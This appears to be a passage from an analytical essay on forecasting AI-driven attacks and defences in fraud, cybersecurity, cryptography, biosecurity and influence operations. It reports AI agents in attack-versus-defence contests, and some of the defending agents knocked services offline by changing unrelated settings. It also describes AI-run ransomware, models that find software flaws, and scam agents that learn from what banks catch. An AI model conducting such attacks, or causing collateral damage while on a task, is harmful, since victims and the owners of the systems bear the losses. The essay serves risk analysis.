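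Even in fraud, it can be hard to tell whether a forecast came true. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and cites estimates above $500 billion a year, so a forecast could come true by one measure and fail by the other. Quick feedback also helps attackers as well as defenders. BCG imagines thousands of scam agents that vary their requests for money, learn which payments the bank's systems catch and share what they learn. A forecaster therefore needs to ask both whether defenders learn quickly and whether they learn faster than attackers.

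### Firms that were not worth attacking

Computer security has some of these features. Attacks are common, but victims often have reasons to keep quiet. A firm can restore encrypted files from a backup, but it can't undo the theft of customer records. Many attackers want money, while others work for governments and have different aims.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how poorly attackers' profit can predict damage. According to Murphy and Stone, it hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in economic losses, yet victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many victims had not installed it in time.

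A bigger budget would not necessarily have helped the credit bureau Equifax, which already had a security executive, a staffed IT department and regular audits. An audit years earlier had found eight weaknesses in the way it installed updates. In March 2017 Equifax learned of a serious flaw in a tool for building web applications and updated most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the intrusion.

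Murphy and Stone expect AI to expose many more firms in this position. Besides making each attack cheaper, it can coach unskilled criminals and hide the habits that help investigators identify a culprit. It can also help attackers use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw. One of the two authors used a 2024 AI model, public descriptions of flaws and the history of changes to the code to exploit several serious flaws within hours. When a software company publishes a fix quickly, it protects the customers who install it but makes it easier to attack those who don't.

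A forecast can reasonably assume that defenders will respond, but in computer security it should allow years for this. These firms may be behaving rationally and may spend more once attacks become common. But Murphy and Stone argue that firms would then all be competing for the same few security specialists, and that old systems take years to modernise. Equifax had already spent two years on a modernisation plan when the attack began. Customers also bear much of the harm, so even a firm that adapts to its own losses will spend too little.

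### What happens when both sides have the same AI?

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests between teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team got an identical vulnerable computer and had 15 minutes, with one agent defending the computer while another attacked the opponent's. The table shows the results for the 46 teams.

| Result | Teams | Share |
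|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent broke in | 13 | 28% |
| Defending agent fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Defending agent fixed a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 24% |
| As above, and no attacker broke in | 7 | 15% |

Defenders seem to win if fixing one flaw counts as success. The advantage disappears when they must also keep the computer's services running, because the defending agents often changed unrelated settings and knocked services offline. Banks face the same difficulty when a strict fraud check turns away honest customers.

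Balassone and colleagues describe the result as near parity, but 23 contests are too few to establish that. The rate of break-ins was 4 points higher than the rate of successful defence with services running, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The strictest measure also disadvantages defenders, because it counts a team that fixed nothing as failing even if no attack on it succeeded. Nobody broke into 33 of the 46 computers. However, defenders had full control of their machines from the start, and attackers had only 15 minutes, less time than real attackers have.

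The contests also gave both sides equal tools by design, so they help a forecaster estimate what happens between a criminal and a firm that runs its own AI defender, but not how many firms will have one.

### Finding flaws and proving software safe

Both attackers and defenders gained powerful new tools in 2026. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) traces the change on the attacking side. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. In July researchers documented the first ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model.

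The same skill lets a software company find flaws in its own products before attackers do, and limiting access to the leading models gives chosen defenders a head start. BCG estimates that models anyone can download catch up with the leading ones in 6 to 12 months. A company that can find flaws and distribute fixes within that time benefits from the head start, but a customer that takes two years to update does not.

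AI may also speed up formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a particular property, such as never crashing with a memory error. This work has been slow, and verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. Murphy and Stone accept that AI may make formal verification practical for some well-equipped companies, but not for most firms.

A single proof can rule out a whole class of attacks on software, including ones nobody has thought of, which fraud controls rarely can. That could make saturation possible for some software. But each proof covers only the properties somebody chose to check, under stated limits, and protects only firms that run the verified version. The security gap between the best-defended firms and the rest should therefore widen. If most attacks hit firms that still use old software, the number of break-ins could rise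 even as average security improves.

### Replacing weak cryptography

Sometimes the speed of replacing old systems matters more than the budget. This could happen if researchers found a mathematical weakness in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet, but not in the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

A working defence would already exist, and the main obstacle would be deploying it rather than its price. Each organisation would have to find every program and device that uses the old algorithms, and both ends of a connection must support the new ones before either can rely on them. Planners expect this to be slow. The US National Security Agency's 2022 timetable for moving the most sensitive American networks to quantum-resistant algorithms runs into the 2030s.

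Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in a widely used cryptographic library, shows what can delay such a change. The fix was simple, and users of affected web servers could install it quickly. But as Murphy and Stone describe, many other products had built-in web servers, and their owners had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to update them. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, the update never came.

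A useful forecast would estimate the share of systems that will have switched by the time an attacker finds the same weakness. Late spending can't fully make up for a slow start, because an attacker who has stored encrypted messages can still read them after the sender upgrades.

Shared cryptography also removes the safety of being one target among many. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a similar problem among organisations whose AI agents all depend on one underlying model. Adding more agents doesn't spread the risk, because one fault affects all of them at once. A forecast that multiplies the average firm's yearly risk by the number of firms would not show this, since the most likely outcome is no loss and the worst is losses at nearly every firm.

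### Biosecurity

Defenders against a deliberately released disease lack nearly all the advantages that banks have against fraud. Successful attacks are rare, so they have no long record of losses to learn from. If a programme halved the chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, the chance of 20 years without one would rise only from 82 per cent to 90 per cent. After 20 such years, the government would therefore have almost no evidence of whether the programme had worked, while a bank that halved its card fraud would know within months.

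The harm is also irreversible, which changes which defenses are worth funding. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if reviewers can't intercept a harmful action and nobody can undo it, only prevention can keep catastrophic losses within a strict limit, however good detection is. Their work concerns AI agents in finance, and the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that nobody can step in. That assumption holds only partly in biology, because doctors can contain an outbreak they notice early, though they can't undo the deaths that have already happened. A forecaster should still give less credit to monitoring in biosecurity than in banking, where a late alarm may save most of the money.

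Nagaraj and Lee also find that each firm underinvests in prevention, and by more when the harm would spread further. If that carries over to disease, underinvestment in pandemic prevention should be very large, since most of the benefit of stopping a pandemic goes to people in other countries.

Biosecurity does have one advantage, because attackers need more than a computer. Happe and colleagues contrast the high cost of setting up a biological laboratory with the tiny cost of running a language model. Just as cheap AI scripts did not remove the need for money mules in fraud, cheap scientific advice doesn't remove the need for equipment, materials and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order are a possible point of control because they can screen orders, but attackers could avoid them by using benchtop machines that make DNA.

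Attackers who want mass death don't need a profit, so raising their costs will deter fewer of them than it would deter fraudsters. There are no loss figures to extrapolate, so a forecast has to rely on measures of the defences: the share of DNA orders that companies screen, the time it takes to produce a vaccine and the results of tests in which investigators pose as suspicious customers. These are imperfect substitutes for loss figures, but they at least change when somebody invests in defence.

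### Influence operations

An influence operation is a covert attempt to change public opinion, usually by a government or someone it has hired. Happe and colleagues cite one for-hire service that used about 100 fake social media accounts and describe how operators use AI to rewrite real news articles from a political angle and to discredit activists.

The main difficulty in forecasting online voter deception is that no one takes a clear financial loss. A bank or customer robbed by a thief loses a definite sum and has a reason to prevent the next theft. But when a fake account misleads a voter, the social media company loses nothing obvious, the voter may never find out, and the harm falls on the public. Companies, governments and researchers each do some of the defending, but none has a reason to pay for all of it, so a forecast can't simply include one defender's budget.

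Shops and payment firms bought already available fraud controls once liability rules made them bear the losses. This suggests that without something similar for influence operations, cheaper detection tools alone probably won't increase defence much.

Influence operations are also poorly measured. Social media companies can count the fake accounts they remove, but that count rises both when operators create more accounts and when the companies search harder. A vendor's count of deepfake attempts has the same problem. The number of real people who saw the posts would be a better measure. Whether the posts changed their minds would be better still, but that is much harder to establish. An AI system that writes ten times as many posts may not reach ten times as many readers, because people have limited time to read. Readers' attention may therefore limit influence operations the way the supply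 of money mules limits fraud.

Operators need accounts on popular sites, and those that use a commercial AI model also need an account with its developer. The sites and developers can close these accounts, but they can't undo the effect of the posts, and countries rarely rerun elections. Operators with government funding can also keep going when a campaign brings in no money.

### Does the technology decide?

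Some researchers think the technology itself favours one side, whatever defenders spend. Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents will favour attackers in the short term, because they cut the cost of attacks more than the cost of defence, although wider access to the same tools may help defenders later. The usual argument is that attackers need only one way in and can keep trying after they fail, while defenders must close every way in and take time to test that each change doesn't break anything.

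Similar claims are common in biology, where pathogens, unlike vaccines, spread by themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that attack and defence there are asymmetric, though he allows that future technology could shift the balance towards defence.

The Course Correct, an essay series on catastrophic risk, objects that no technology has a single balance between offence and defence. In its hypothetical example, seizing half of a mountainous neighbour's territory would cost a country three times as much as the defence. Seizing all of it might cost only as much as the defence, because the neighbour has too few people to guard everything. Invading a more exposed neighbour might cost half as much as defending it, although the weapons are the same in all three cases.

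The essay adds that a defence against one danger can make another worse. In its example, strong border walls make it safer for a hostile neighbour to release a disease, because the disease is less likely to spread back. The example is invented, so it shows only that such an effect is possible.

The fraud evidence partly supports each view. The nature of the attack clearly matters, because the same bank has very different odds of stopping a redirected invoice and a fake investment fund, and extra spending doesn't remove the difference. But firms with access to the same technology also get very different results. In the 2025 government test, one passive liveness product let through about an eighth as many fakes as its nearest rival. Many of the British payment firms with the worst scam rates cut them by more than half, using tools that other firms already had.

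The technology view would be stronger if even the best-defended institutions began to lose ground. A rise in an industry's total losses is weaker evidence, because it could come entirely from the industry's weakest members.

### A worked forecast

An example with invented attack figures shows how much the share of well-defended targets matters. Suppose criminals attack 200 firms a year, chosen at random, and succeed against 5 per cent of well-defended firms and 20 per cent of the rest. If 32 per cent of firms are well defended, which is the share of British businesses that had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, criminals break into about 30 firms a year.

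Now suppose AI lets attackers make 1,000 attacks. A forecaster who ignores defenders multiplies the original 30 break-ins by five and predicts about 150. But AI also changes how often attacks succeed. Suppose well-defended firms use it to cut the success rate against them to 2 per cent, while the other firms do nothing and the rate against them rises to 30 per cent. The forecast becomes 210, even though AI has made the well-defended firms safer than before.

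The next table varies the share of well-defended firms. Its last column shows the results if the technology instead favours attackers, so that they succeed against 10 per cent of well-defended firms.

| Share of firms that are well defended | Break-ins if AI helps those firms (2% succeed) | Break-ins if AI favours attackers (10% succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 210 | 236 |
| 50% | 160 | 200 |
| 80% | 76 | 140 |
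| 96% | 31 | 108 |

If 32 per cent of firms are well defended, whether the new technology helps defenders hardly affects the total number of break-ins, because most happen at firms that don't use the new defences. Doubling or tripling the share of well-defended firms would affect the total far more. At 96 per cent, the technology matters most, because break-ins return to their pre-AI level if it helps defenders and are more than three times that level if it doesn't. Forecasters who study only leading technology companies will therefore tend to think the outcome depends on the technology, while those who study ordinary firms will think it depends on adoption.

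The example assumes that attacks are spread evenly across firms. If criminals could tell which firms were weak and attacked only those, they would break in about 300 times at the 32 per cent level. The share of firms that install updates within two weeks is also uncertain, because firms don't always follow their own update policies, as happened at Equifax. If only 20 per cent of firms install them that quickly, the original forecast of 210 break-ins rises to 244.
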